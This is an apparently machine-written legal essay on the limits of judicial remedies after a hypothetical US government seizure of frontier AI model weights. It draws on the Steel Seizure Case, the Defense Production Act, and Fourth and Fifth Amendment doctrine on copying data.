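# Copied Model Weights and the Limits of Judicial Remedy After a Government Seizure

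## How the steel mills were seized and returned, and why copied weights differ

When US officials take private property without legal authority, the owner can sue, and a court can order the officials to return it if the owner wins. If return is impossible or would come too late to help, courts mostly award money. Both remedies developed for property such as land, ships and factories, and they work poorly for model weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model behaves. They are stored as files, which anyone who holds them can copy exactly. Suppose a president seized the weights of a frontier AI developer (one of the few companies building the most capable models) without authority from Congress. A court could order officials to return the computers, but it would be much harder to ensure that they had given up every copy, let alone whatever they had learned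 from the copies.

No court has ruled on a seizure of model weights, so any prediction of what a court would do has to draw on related cases. The natural starting point is the Steel Seizure Case of 1952, in which President Truman took over most of the steel industry and returned it within eight weeks.

### The steel seizure as a physical event

In the spring of 1952, the United States was fighting in Korea, and the United Steelworkers of America had called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons. On 8 April, a few hours before the strike was due, he signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

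The furnaces and the people who knew how to run them stayed in place under the order, which the U.S. Supreme Court printed as an appendix to its decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Sawyer called on the president of each seized company to serve as operating manager for the United States. Unless Sawyer directed otherwise, the existing managements carried on, collecting and paying out money in their own companies' names, and the companies could go on paying dividends and interest. The government acquired the right to give directions, including the right to set wages and working conditions, which the strike was about.

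The companies obeyed under protest and went to court at once. Their lawyers reached a judge's house within half an hour of the end of Truman's broadcast announcing the seizure. The case then moved like this:

- **9 April:** Judge Alexander Holtzoff refuses a temporary restraining order.
- **29 April:** Judge David Pine issues an opinion in the companies' favour.
- **30 April:** Pine enters a preliminary injunction, and the Court of Appeals stays it the same day.
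- **3 May:** the Supreme Court agrees to hear the case.
- **12–13 May:** the Court hears argument.
- **2 June:** the Court rules for the companies, 55 days after the seizure.

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order in an emergency after little or no hearing, and it lasts days. A preliminary injunction follows a hearing and lasts until final judgment. A stay suspends a lower court's order, usually during an appeal. All three are forms of interim relief, which means any court order that governs the parties until the court decides the case.

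Interim relief did very little for the steel companies. Pine issued an injunction ordering Sawyer to give up the plants, and the steelworkers walked out within minutes of hearing the news. But the Court of Appeals voted 5–4 to suspend the injunction, and on 3 May the Supreme Court left the government in possession but barred it from raising wages while the case was pending. The companies had won in the trial court after three weeks, but the government held the mills for nearly five more.

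The owners could more or less tolerate the wait because they got their mills back. Truman restored control to them immediately after the ruling of 2 June. This took little more than ending federal direction, because the company presidents had been running the mills as managers for the United States. Return did not undo everything, and the Court itself had thought the damage from federal operation "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement". The strike also resumed, with 560,000 workers involved, and ended on 24 July on essentially the terms the union had proposed four months earlier. But after 2 June, anyone could see that the government no longer had the mills.

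### What the Court held

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court, which divided 6–3. A president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and Black found it in neither. Two statutes let a president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. That left inherent power, which a president claims directly from the Constitution. Black held that neither the command of the armed forces nor the general grant of executive power authorized the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson joined the majority but wrote separately, and later courts have found his framework the most useful. A president has the most power when acting with Congress's express or implied authorization. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, the president is in a "zone of twilight" and the answer is uncertain. A president has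 the least power when acting against Congress's express or implied will, and a court can then uphold the action only by finding that Congress had no power to act on the matter.

Some of the six justices in the majority left open the possibility that a president could lawfully seize property in an emergency. Justice Tom Clark thought presidents have some inherent power in grave emergencies but must follow any procedure Congress has laid down. Justice Harold Burton declined to rule out a different answer in more extreme circumstances. A government defending a seizure of weights would surely start from those two opinions and describe its emergency as worse than a steel strike.

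### Weights, copies and know-how

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, consists of a fairly short program and an enormous table of numbers called weights. The program converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and predicts the next piece of text. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over a vast quantity of text, until the predictions are good. Nearly all of the expense comes from finding the right weights.

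Once a model is trained, its weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second network line can transfer in about 27 minutes. The copy runs exactly as well as the original and can itself be copied without loss. The developer still has the original throughout, so there may be no missing files to show that copying took place.

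A holder of the weights can also use them to make a derived model, either by training them further or by training a second model on the original model's outputs, a technique called distillation. A distilled model need not contain any of the original files. People who run and study the weights also gain know-how, which here means what they learn about building or running a model, whether or not they write it down.

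If steel mills could be copied like model weights, the Secretary of Commerce could have returned every mill on 2 June and still had an identical set in full production elsewhere, and perhaps another set that the companies had never heard of. Federal officials could have kept any know-how they gained during the seizure, but the companies' own managers ran the mills throughout, so officials had little occasion to learn steelmaking and could not have done much with the knowledge without a mill.

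(The contrast depends on copying, and a seizure of an AI company need not involve any. A president could follow Truman's pattern: leave the weights on the developer's own machines, leave the developer's staff in charge, and give them orders. If officials really did stop there, a court could end that seizure about as cleanly as the Supreme Court ended the one in 1952. The trouble is that officials would have a strong reason not to stop there, and the developer might have no way to check.)

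How much the difference matters also depends on two legal concepts, irreparable harm and mootness. Irreparable harm is harm that a later judgment, including an award of money, could not adequately repair. A party seeking a preliminary injunction normally has to show that it faces such harm, and in 1952 the government argued that the steel companies did not, since they could sue for compensation afterwards. Mootness is the rule that a federal court must dismiss a case once it can no longer give the winner any effective relief. If copying weights is permanent, a judge has a strong reason to forbid it on the first day. By the sixtieth day, however, the government can use the same fact to argue that the copying is over and the court has nothing useful left to order.

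### How real the prospect is

As of early December 2026, the US government is not known to have seized a frontier developer's weights, but it has threatened to use a different kind of compulsion.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains that the threat arose from a dispute over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, which ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth had told the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days.

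The Defense Production Act is one of the two statutes that Truman passed over. In 1952 it contained a procedure for taking property, which the government's lawyers dismissed as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress renewed only three of the Act's seven original titles in 1953 and let the others expire, including Title II, which granted the power to requisition property. A president therefore could not use Title II to take model weights outright today.

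The surviving powers mostly let the government make companies do business with it. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of others. For Anthropic, that would mean serving the Pentagon before other customers, with the same product, and Rozenshtein regards this power as well established. Title I also lets the president require a capable company to accept and perform a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks national defense requires. This broader power is largely untested. The government used it to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War and has rarely used it since, though both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Title VII lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in a since-rescinded order requiring AI companies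 to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights.

Rozenshtein considers two demands that Hegseth might have been making. The first was for the existing Claude without the contractual limits on its use. The government would call that the same product on different terms, while Anthropic would call it a product it sells to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. The second possible demand was for a Claude retrained to remove its built-in restrictions. That looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly let a president order one. By default, the regulations under the Act allow a company to reject an order for an item it does not supply.

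Neither of these is a demand for the weights themselves. Rozenshtein's reasoning suggests that such a demand would be hard to defend under the Act, since Anthropic ordinarily sells the use of Claude and not the files. Officials might reply that the files are "materials" that the president can allocate, and it is unclear which side would win.

If the president instead took the weights on inherent power alone, the parties would argue over where the seizure fell in Jackson's scheme. The developer could argue that Congress once granted a power to requisition property and then withdrew it, which puts the president in the weakest position. The government could answer that Congress expressed no view on AI when it let the requisition title expire in 1953, and has been silent on the question. The developer's argument seems somewhat weaker than the steel companies' was, because in 1947 Congress had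 considered and rejected an amendment to allow emergency seizures in labour disputes, and Truman then made such a seizure.

A practical point in Rozenshtein's article may matter more than any of this. Because refusing an order under the Act can be a crime, the likeliest course for a company is to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. The steel companies also complied under protest, and it cost them little that they could not get back. A developer that hands over its weights under protest has already done the thing it is asking the court to prevent. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court, so long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. (The dispute did go to court later, over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.)

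The Act has had an expiry date since 1950, and at the time of Hegseth's threat that date was 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress then extended it by ten weeks, to 11 December 2026, in one sentence of a long stopgap funding bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September. The bill became law the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. By 30 November Congress had not passed another funding bill, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, although one senator on the Appropriations Committee expected a further stopgap lasting until February or March. Any such bill would also have to extend the Act, or most of the Act's powers would lapse, as they have before, most recently in October and November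 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A lapse would remove the main lawful way of compelling an AI developer to deal with the Pentagon, but it would not restrain a president who claimed not to need a statute.

### The argument to be tested

The case for treating a seizure of weights differently from a seizure of mills goes as follows.

1. Nobody can reliably undo the copying of weights. A court cannot be sure that officials have surrendered every copy, every derived model and everything they learned.
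2. The ordinary remedies for an unlawful seizure depend on undoing it or on paying for it.
3. Payment is inadequate when the property is a frontier model's weights.
4. So if courts keep to their ordinary timing, an unlawful seizure of weights will go largely unremedied, even when the owner wins.
5. So courts should either decide these cases faster or demand more of the government before they let it copy the weights or keep what it has copied.

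Whether the copying can be undone depends on computers and the people who use them, and the answer may differ for files, derived models and know-how. The claim about payment is partly a question of law. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, but it is not obvious that copying counts as a taking when the owner keeps the original. The word "largely" is also imprecise, because an order forbidding officials to use the copies could be quite valuable to a developer even if no one could prove that every copy was gone.

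The final step does not follow from the others by logic alone, because a judge who hurries can get a real emergency wrong, and that mistake may also be permanent. It is also unclear how fast a court would need to be. In the steel case, three levels of courts moved unusually fast and still took 55 days from seizure to final ruling, and the government held the mills for almost all of that time. On the figures above, officials could copy the weights in less than half an hour.

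## What can be given back: custody, copies and know-how

A government that seizes an AI developer may take four things: control of the premises and machines, the files that hold the weights, models derived from those weights, and know-how. They differ in whether officials can return them, whether the developer can check that they have been returned, and what the government may keep.

| What officials take | Can they return it? | Can the developer check? | What the government may keep |
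|---|---|---|---|
| Control of premises and machines | Yes | Yes, with some technical work | Nothing |
| Weight files | They can hand over a copy, but cannot easily show that it was the only one | Only that the copy is complete | Other copies |
| Derived models | They can hand over or delete the ones they disclose | Only for models it knows about | Undisclosed models, and copies of disclosed ones |
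| Know-how | No | No | Whatever its staff and contractors remember |

### Rivalrous and non-rivalrous property

Courts can return some intangible things, so the fact that weights are information does not by itself explain why they are harder to give back than premises and machines.

In 1938 the owners of a struggling shipping company, Dollar Steamship Lines, handed their shares to the US Maritime Commission, a federal agency, as part of a deal that brought the company a subsidy and loans. By 1943 the company had repaid its debt to the government, and the owners wanted the shares back. They said they had only pledged the shares as security for the debt, but the commission said the transfer was outright. It was considering offers from buyers when the owners sued its members. In *Land v. Dollar* (1947), the US Supreme Court held that the trial court could hear the case. If the commissioners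 had no right to the shares, the owners could recover them and were not "relegated to the Court of Claims", which could only award money.

A share is intangible. It consists of rights, such as the right to vote and to receive dividends, and the paper certificate is only evidence of who holds them. This made no difference to the Court, and Justice Stanley Reed, who wrote separately, described a victory for the owners as the transfer of a piece of paper from the commission to them. The owners did win, and in a later round of the case, also called *Land v. Dollar* (1951), a federal appeals court listed the blocks of shares that had to be returned, the largest of them 2,100,000 shares of B stock. The government then sued in California to establish its own title, and a judge temporarily barred the owners from exercising "effective possession". But there was no doubt that the owners had the certificates,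 and in *United States v. Dollar* (1951) the US District Court for the Northern District of California described them as "now in possession" of the certificates.

Economists call property rivalrous when only one party can hold it at a time. Land, ships, steel mills and company shares are all rivalrous. So is a bitcoin, although it exists only as data, because once its holder has sent it to someone else, the network rejects any attempt by the first holder to spend it. Weights are non-rivalrous, because a copy leaves the original holder with everything they had before. A factory blueprint is similar, even though it is on paper, because anyone with a camera can copy the drawing and leave the sheet behind. A court trying to return something therefore needs to consider whether the government will still have it after the owner gets it back.

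When officials copy a developer's weights, the developer loses its position as the only holder. Officials cannot restore that position by handing over a copy, because the developer has had one all along. Whether the loss counts as a taking in law is a separate question.

### Premises and machines

Giving back custody is fairly simple. Officials leave, and the developer changes the locks, passwords and access keys. Frontier developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so both the seizure and the return might consist largely of transferring control of accounts.

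Checking returned computers takes more work than checking a returned steel mill, because officials with administrator access could have left hidden accounts or monitoring software behind. But the developer can search the machines once it has them back and, at worst, wipe them and reinstall everything from backups it trusts. It cannot recover the computing time that officials used during the seizure, just as the steel companies could not recover the weeks Sawyer controlled their mills in 1952, but the government retains none of that time.

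### The weight files

A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill a 2-terabyte file. Copying that file would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and less than 3 minutes at 100 gigabits a second. Real transfers are somewhat slower because drives and network equipment add delays.

The leading closed developers mostly keep the sizes of their models secret, but 2 trillion parameters is a reasonable guess based on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Mistral's Large 4 has 1 trillion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). One byte per parameter is also a reasonable guess, though it may be too high. 4o4 AI's *DeepSeek V4 almost on the frontier a fraction of the price* lists DeepSeek's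 V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and 865 gigabytes, or about half a byte per parameter. Copying that model would take under 12 minutes on the slower line.

The conclusion does not depend much on these guesses. A model of 10 trillion parameters at two bytes each, ten times the size of the example, would take about four and a half hours on the slower line and 27 minutes on the faster one.

Copies also accumulate without anyone deciding to keep one. Operators load the same weights onto many separate groups of chips to serve many users, and data centres routinely make backups. After a few weeks of government use, even an honest official might struggle to list every place where the weights had been.

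When officials return a file, the developer can compute its checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file does. A matching checksum confirms that the file is complete and unaltered. But the developer already has a complete file and wants to know whether the government has another, which a checksum can't show. Proving that every other copy is gone is much harder, and a court would face that problem when writing its final order.

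### Derived models

Officials may also have used the weights to make a new model, most simply through further training. This adjusts the finished weights on a smaller set of examples, so the new model inherits most of what the developer paid for. Stanciuc reports that Mistral did this with its own Large 4 before publishing it, and that three weeks of extra training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. Officials with a seized model could do the same for whatever tasks they cared about.

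Many numbers in the resulting file are slightly different, so its checksum no longer matches the original's and a search for exact copies would miss it. An expert who could open both files would probably still recognise the connection, because most of the numbers would have changed very little.

Distillation, which trains a second model on the original's outputs, leaves less to recognise. Having the weights helps here, because it lets officials record more than the text. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "take the tablets with", for instance, it might give 60% to "food", 25% to "water" and 5% to "milk". The finished text contains only the word that the model picked, while the probabilities also reveal how it ranked the alternatives. A common method of distillation adjusts the second model to reduce

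$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the original's probability for word $i$ and $q_i$ is the second model's. The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly. The second model can have a different size and design from the original, and none of its weights need match.

Returning a derived model has no obvious meaning, since the developer never had it. Officials could hand it over and delete their own copies, but the developer would find the deletion as hard to verify as it is for the original weights. The developer would also have to find out that the model existed. If officials had trained it on classified records, they would have a serious reason not to hand it over, because models can sometimes reproduce their training data.

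### Know-how

Some of a frontier developer's know-how is written down in code, training recipes and records of failed experiments, which officials could copy as easily as the weights. The rest is tacit, meaning that people have it without having put it into words. Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain.

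History offers some evidence on how long absorbed know-how lasts. In November 1918, a week before the armistice, Congress provided for the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents. The government took more than 4,500 chemical patents, and the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of them to American firms from 1919 to 1926. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) measured the effect of this licensing on American invention. The patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses, and the licensed patents fell into 336 of the 7,248 subclasses they studied. Using 128,953 patents from 1875 to 1939, they compared the change in American patenting in those 336 subclasses with the change in the others. The comparison allows for anything that affected the whole chemical industry, such as tariffs or better scientific education.

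American inventors produced about 20% more patents in the subclasses with licences. The full effect appeared after eight or nine years and lasted through the 1930s. French inventors, who could not take out the licences, showed no such increase. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Firms chose which patents to license, and when Moser and Voena counted only each patent's main subclass, the increase fell to 8%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Even on that count, subclasses with more licences did significantly better. If the effect was real, the government could not have reversed it by giving the patents back in 1930, because by then American chemists had learned to do the work.

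The confiscated German patents alone taught American firms surprisingly little. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from the patents and could not. The German firm BASF had left critical details of its Haber–Bosch process for making ammonia out of its patent application, and American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process. Moser and Voena also found that, for the chemical company Du Pont, a licence of its own was associated with about four times as many additional patents as a licence issued to another firm. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if firms learned mainly by making the products.

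The Allies met the same problem on a much larger scale after the Second World War, when American, British and French teams went through German factories and laboratories, copying documents and questioning staff. *Science, Technology, and Know-How* (O'Reagan, 2014) describes how British officials at first had great faith in written reports. They put competing firms on the same investigating team, so that no firm could keep the interesting parts to itself, and sent the reports to libraries in industrial cities. By October 1946 the Board of Trade, the ministry in charge, had decided that the reports were "quite insufficient" for a new user to set up and run a German process. An association of chemical manufacturers complained that much of the know-how was "impossible to put into words". Officials increasingly let individual firms send their own staff on long visits to German plants, even though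 this favoured those firms over their competitors. O'Reagan concludes that the full transfer of technology never happened in most fields, though the exceptions include jets, submarines and magnetic tape.

Two governments had a similar experience with the American plutonium bomb. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, includes a study written with Graham Spinardi of how they tried to copy it. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description, and Soviet scientists still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and they wrote a working manual from memory. In 1944 British planners had imagined a post-war atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000, not counting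 industrial workers, and the bomb it tested that year differed from the American design. (Both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, so not all of the delay came from missing know-how, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge.)

Model weights are a working product, unlike a patent or a bomb diagram, which describes something the reader still has to make. *Learning to build the bomb*, an article in Physics Today, quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as something people can store and copy by impersonal means, "such as in written documents or computer files". Weights fit this definition because they are computer files, but they also resemble tacit knowledge, such as a craftsman's skill, because nobody can fully explain in words what the numbers do. Officials who took the weights and the software that runs them could therefore use the model without most of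 the people who built it.

The history seems a better guide when it comes to building the next model. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who has a few years' experience on the technical side of a frontier developer, argues that there is no settled recipe for a leading model, that a handful of particular researchers make the difference, and that the government cannot seize tacit knowledge or force people to do their best work. The essay cites Meta, which hired leading researchers on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and had still not caught up with the top American labs when the essay appeared in 2026.

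This is one insider's opinion, and the essay explains why it may not hold for long. Developers are trying to automate as much of their research as they can. To the extent that they succeed, what their researchers now know will move into software, which officials can copy. The seized model might even supply some of the missing expertise. Unlike a steel mill, a model that is good at programming can help its new holders learn to run it, modify it and train its successor.

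A court cannot order officials to forget what they learned. A judge could perhaps restrict what they work on afterwards, but the developer would have no way to inspect what they remembered. Mackenzie and Spinardi argue, however, that tacit knowledge dies with the people who have it unless they pass it on, and that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons by letting this happen. If they are right, a government team that stopped working with the model would gradually lose some of its know-how.

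### How quickly weights lose their value

A government could keep a copy of the weights forever, but the copy might not be worth much for long. New models appear constantly, which is probably the best reason to doubt that copying weights does permanent harm. jhallard calls access to an existing model "a depreciating asset" because the model is no longer at the frontier within three months, and within a year it may be worse than what a capable hobbyist can run.

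Once a freely downloadable model matches the best closed one, a seized copy of the closed model gives the government little that it could not have had for free. The time this takes is one measure of how quickly the copy loses its value. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, using data from METR, a research group that measures the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead corresponds to handling tasks $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long.

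Mozilla promotes open software and might like the gap to look small, but other estimates are close. Mozilla also cites the research group Epoch AI, which finds an average gap of about four months on its own index. The model-hosting company Hugging Face puts the gap at two to five months in its Fall 2026 report, according to the *Open source* page of the news tracker AIAIAI.FYI. Individual models can be overtaken even sooner. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that when Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, it overtook GLM-5.2, a month-old open model, and came just behind the best closed models on many benchmarks.

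So the copying may be permanent, but most of the advantage from having the copied file probably is not. That weakens the case for treating a seizure of weights as a disaster without end. It also makes delay more costly, because the advantage is concentrated in the period before a court would normally decide anything. Suppose, crudely, that the advantage falls in a straight line from its full value on the day of the seizure to nothing after 4.4 months, or about 134 days. The share of the total that the government has enjoyed by day $t$ is then

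$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{t}{134}\right)^2$$

The first week accounts for about 10% of the total loss, and the first 55 days, the time between the steel seizure and the Supreme Court's ruling, for about 65%. A year-long lawsuit would end long after there was anything left to protect. The lead would not actually decline in a straight line, since rivals release models at irregular intervals, and an unreleased model might keep its lead for longer. But under any reasonable curve, much of the loss would come in the early weeks.

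Some of what the government gained could last longer. Officials could go on training the copied weights, which would slow their decline. As jhallard points out, an older model would work well for some military purposes, where reliability matters more than the newest abilities. Know-how may also become more valuable even as the files lose value. The confiscated German patents ran for 17 years from the date of grant, so nearly all of them had expired by 1936, but the extra American patenting that Moser and Voena found continued to the end of the decade.

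## Whether copying is a seizure or a taking when the owner keeps the original

Officials who only copied a developer's weights could answer a lawsuit by saying that the developer still has everything it had before. That defense matters under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Fifth, which requires compensation for a taking. The developer could also argue, as the steel companies did, that the president had no authority to give the order, an argument that may not depend on either amendment.

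### Copying as a seizure

Under the Fourth Amendment, officials seize property when they meaningfully interfere with someone's "possessory interests" in it. Towing a car qualifies, but copying a file is harder to classify because the test does not specify whether the owner's interest lies in having the data or in being the only one who has it.

The government's best precedent is probably the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987). Police were in a flat investigating a shooting when an officer saw stereo equipment he suspected was stolen. He moved some of it to read the serial numbers and wrote them down. The Court held that writing down the numbers was not a seizure, because it did not interfere with the occupant's possession of the numbers or the equipment. Moving the equipment to expose the numbers, however, was an unlawful search. A government lawyer could argue that a model's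 weights are also numbers, so copying them seizes nothing if the owner keeps the original.

The law professor Orin Kerr (2010), in *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Computer Data*, explains why that comparison fails. The officer had already read each serial number when he wrote it down, so his note only saved him from forgetting it. A computer can copy a whole drive that nobody has looked at, which gives the government information it did not have before. Kerr concludes that copying unread data is normally a seizure, and retracts the contrary view he took in 2005.

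He also compares two ways of getting the same files. In one, police take a suspect's computer, copy its contents and quickly give the suspect the copy. Everyone agrees that the police have seized the data. In the other, they leave the computer and take the copy. The only serious difference is who ends up with the hardware, and most people care much less about the hardware than the data.

On Kerr's test, copying weights is clearly a seizure, because no official would read a trillion numbers before copying them. His reasoning applies a little less directly, since it concerns police preserving evidence for a prosecution, whereas these officials would want to use the model. But using someone's property seems, if anything, a greater interference than storing it.

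Courts have divided over whether copying files is a seizure only if the owner loses access to them, or whether losing exclusive control is enough. In *United States v. Gorshkov* (2001), FBI agents downloaded files from a server in Russia, and a federal judge found no seizure because the files remained "intact and unaltered" and their owner could still reach them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took a similar view in *United States v. Rosenow* in April 2022, after officials had told Yahoo to preserve a user's messages. It reasoned that preservation did not stop the user from accessing his account, in a passage reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. That October the court removed the passage and left the question open, as Kerr (2023) points out in *Model Motion to Suppress Contents of an Internet Account*. In 2014 a panel of the Second Circuit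 held that keeping copies of a man's files was a seizure because it deprived him of exclusive control, but the full court vacated that decision without deciding that question.

More recent rulings tend to protect an owner's exclusive control over data. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), an arson case, the Colorado Supreme Court found that a suspect had a possessory interest in his Google search history. It held that copying the history interfered with that interest, even though he could still see it, because copying infringed his right to exclude others and control how they used the data.

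The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the fullest recent discussion of this question in *Richman v. United States* (2025). Daniel Richman, a law professor, let the FBI copy his computer in 2017 for a limited purpose. The government later searched the copy under warrants, closed the investigation in 2021, and searched his files again in 2025 without a warrant. The court held that keeping the files was an ongoing seizure because Richman still had an interest in deciding who could access copies of them. The seizure had been reasonable while the government left the files alone, but the new search made it unreasonable, and the court ordered the government to return the files.

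*Richman* would help a developer considerably. It treats possession of a copy as a continuing interference, so the developer would not have to show that everything unlawful happened in the half-hour when officials made the copy. The opinion also describes an earlier case in the same court, in which a magistrate judge rejected the argument that copies made by the government are government property. (A more senior judge reversed the result because the government had applied for a new warrant, but agreed that the owners had legitimate possessory concerns.)

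But *Richman* is a trial-court decision about one man's highly sensitive personal files. It also applies a two-part test from the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court above it: officials must have interfered meaningfully with possessory interests, and in a way that the common law would have recognised as a property tort. Government lawyers could ask which traditional tort covers copying that leaves the original untouched. The developer could cite a 2016 Arkansas decision that electronic data can be wrongfully converted, but that decision is modern law, and the D.C. Circuit looked to history.

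The Supreme Court has not settled the question. *Digital Duplications* (2016), a student note in the Harvard Law Review, found it "somewhat shockingly" unclear whether copying and keeping data was a search, a seizure, both or neither. Ten years later, the ACLU (2026) was still arguing that such copying is a seizure. The ACLU's paper cites one Supreme Court statement that is useful to a developer, that confidential business information "has long been recognized as property".

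The files may also sit on a cloud company's machines, and under the third-party doctrine people can lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to someone else. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can Copying Data Be a Fourth Amendment Seizure*, Kerr criticises *Seymour* because he thinks copying is a seizure only if looking at the data would be a search, and he doubts that looking at search terms a user has sent to Google is a search. The case for protection is stronger for weights kept behind passwords and encryption, even on rented machines. In June 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), *Chatrie v. United States* held by 6–3 that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location records from a company. That decision concerned personal privacy, so its effect on a company's files is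 uncertain.

Officials might instead order the cloud company to copy the weights. In *United States v. Dallmann* (2024), a case discussed on The Volokh Conspiracy, a federal judge in Nevada held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when Google preserved an account on the government's orders, because Google was a private actor. If other courts agreed, the owner might have no Fourth Amendment claim until officials collected the copy.

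Even a clear seizure is unconstitutional only if it is unreasonable. Courts presume that a seizure without a warrant is unreasonable, but they recognise exceptions, and the government would surely claim an emergency.

### Copying as a taking

The Fifth Amendment question is less certain. Much depends on what the court thinks the owner has lost.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered test data that a pesticide maker had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its products. The law allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and to use it when considering competitors' applications. The Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause and that disclosure destroys the owner's right to exclude others. Monsanto could still use its own data, but the Court considered this irrelevant because the secret's value was the advantage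 it gave Monsanto over its competitors.

A developer with secret weights could make a similar argument, and in one respect a stronger one. Monsanto chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell pesticides, and the Court found a potential taking only for data submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. A developer whose weights officials seized would have made no such bargain. But Monsanto's complaint was about competitors. If officials kept the weights secret and used them only inside the government, the developer would keep its advantage over other AI companies. It would lose the government as a paying customer. It would also lose the power to refuse uses it objected to, which was the subject of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It is unclear whether a court would count those losses as a taking of the trade secret.

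In *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Merrick Garland* (2023), the Copyright Office demanded that a small print-on-demand publisher give the Library of Congress physical copies of its books or pay fines. The D.C. Circuit found a taking because the government was appropriating the copies themselves, even though the publisher would have kept its texts and could have printed more books. The government argued that the deposit was part of a bargain for copyright protection. The Congressional Research Service's *D.C. Circuit Finds Mandatory Copyright Deposit Requirement an Unconstitutional Taking* explains that this argument failed because an owner no longer has to deposit anything to keep a copyright. According to the property law blog Inverse Condemnation (2023), the court said the surrender might have been voluntary if publishers had a simple way to opt out of copyright.

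So an owner's ability to make another copy does not excuse taking a physical one. But the publisher would have lost books that cost money to print and post. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the Copyright Office had at one point asked for digital copies of most of the titles instead. A ruling about printed books does not establish that handing over those files would have been a taking, and model weights are much more like the files.

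The government would get more help from *Jim Olive Photography v. University of Houston* (2021). A state university put a photographer's picture on its website without permission. The Texas Supreme Court held that this was not a per se taking, which automatically requires compensation, as physical appropriation does. The photographer still owned the copyright and could license the picture and stop others from using it. On this view, the university's infringement deprived him of a fee but did not take his property.

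Unlike a photograph on public display, a closed model's weights depend largely on secrecy for their value. The Texas decision also does not bind federal courts. *Monsanto* therefore seems the better guide if officials publish the weights or pass them to a rival. If they do neither, the developer's taking claim is weaker than its seizure claim. The developer might not want to win the taking claim anyway, because the usual remedy is money.

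### Three ways to get the model

Suppose first that agents remove the only servers holding the weights. The developer can no longer run its model, so this is a seizure on any of the theories above. It is also easy to describe as a taking, since the government has physically appropriated the machines. The remaining arguments would be about justification and payment. If officials returned a copy of the files the next day, the developer could resume work on other machines, but on Kerr's reasoning the government would still be holding seized data.

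If agents copy the files instead of removing the servers, the developer probably has a good seizure claim and an uncertain taking claim. This result is awkward because the law is clearest about removing servers, which is easier to reverse than copying.

In the third case, officials demand access to the model through a secure terminal. They type requests and read the answers but copy nothing, and the weights stay on the developer's machines. *Hicks* and Kerr both distinguish looking from taking, so using the terminal to inspect confidential files would be a search, but taking notes on what they read would probably not be a separate seizure. This distinction disadvantages a developer worried about know-how, because officials would acquire much of it by watching and remembering.
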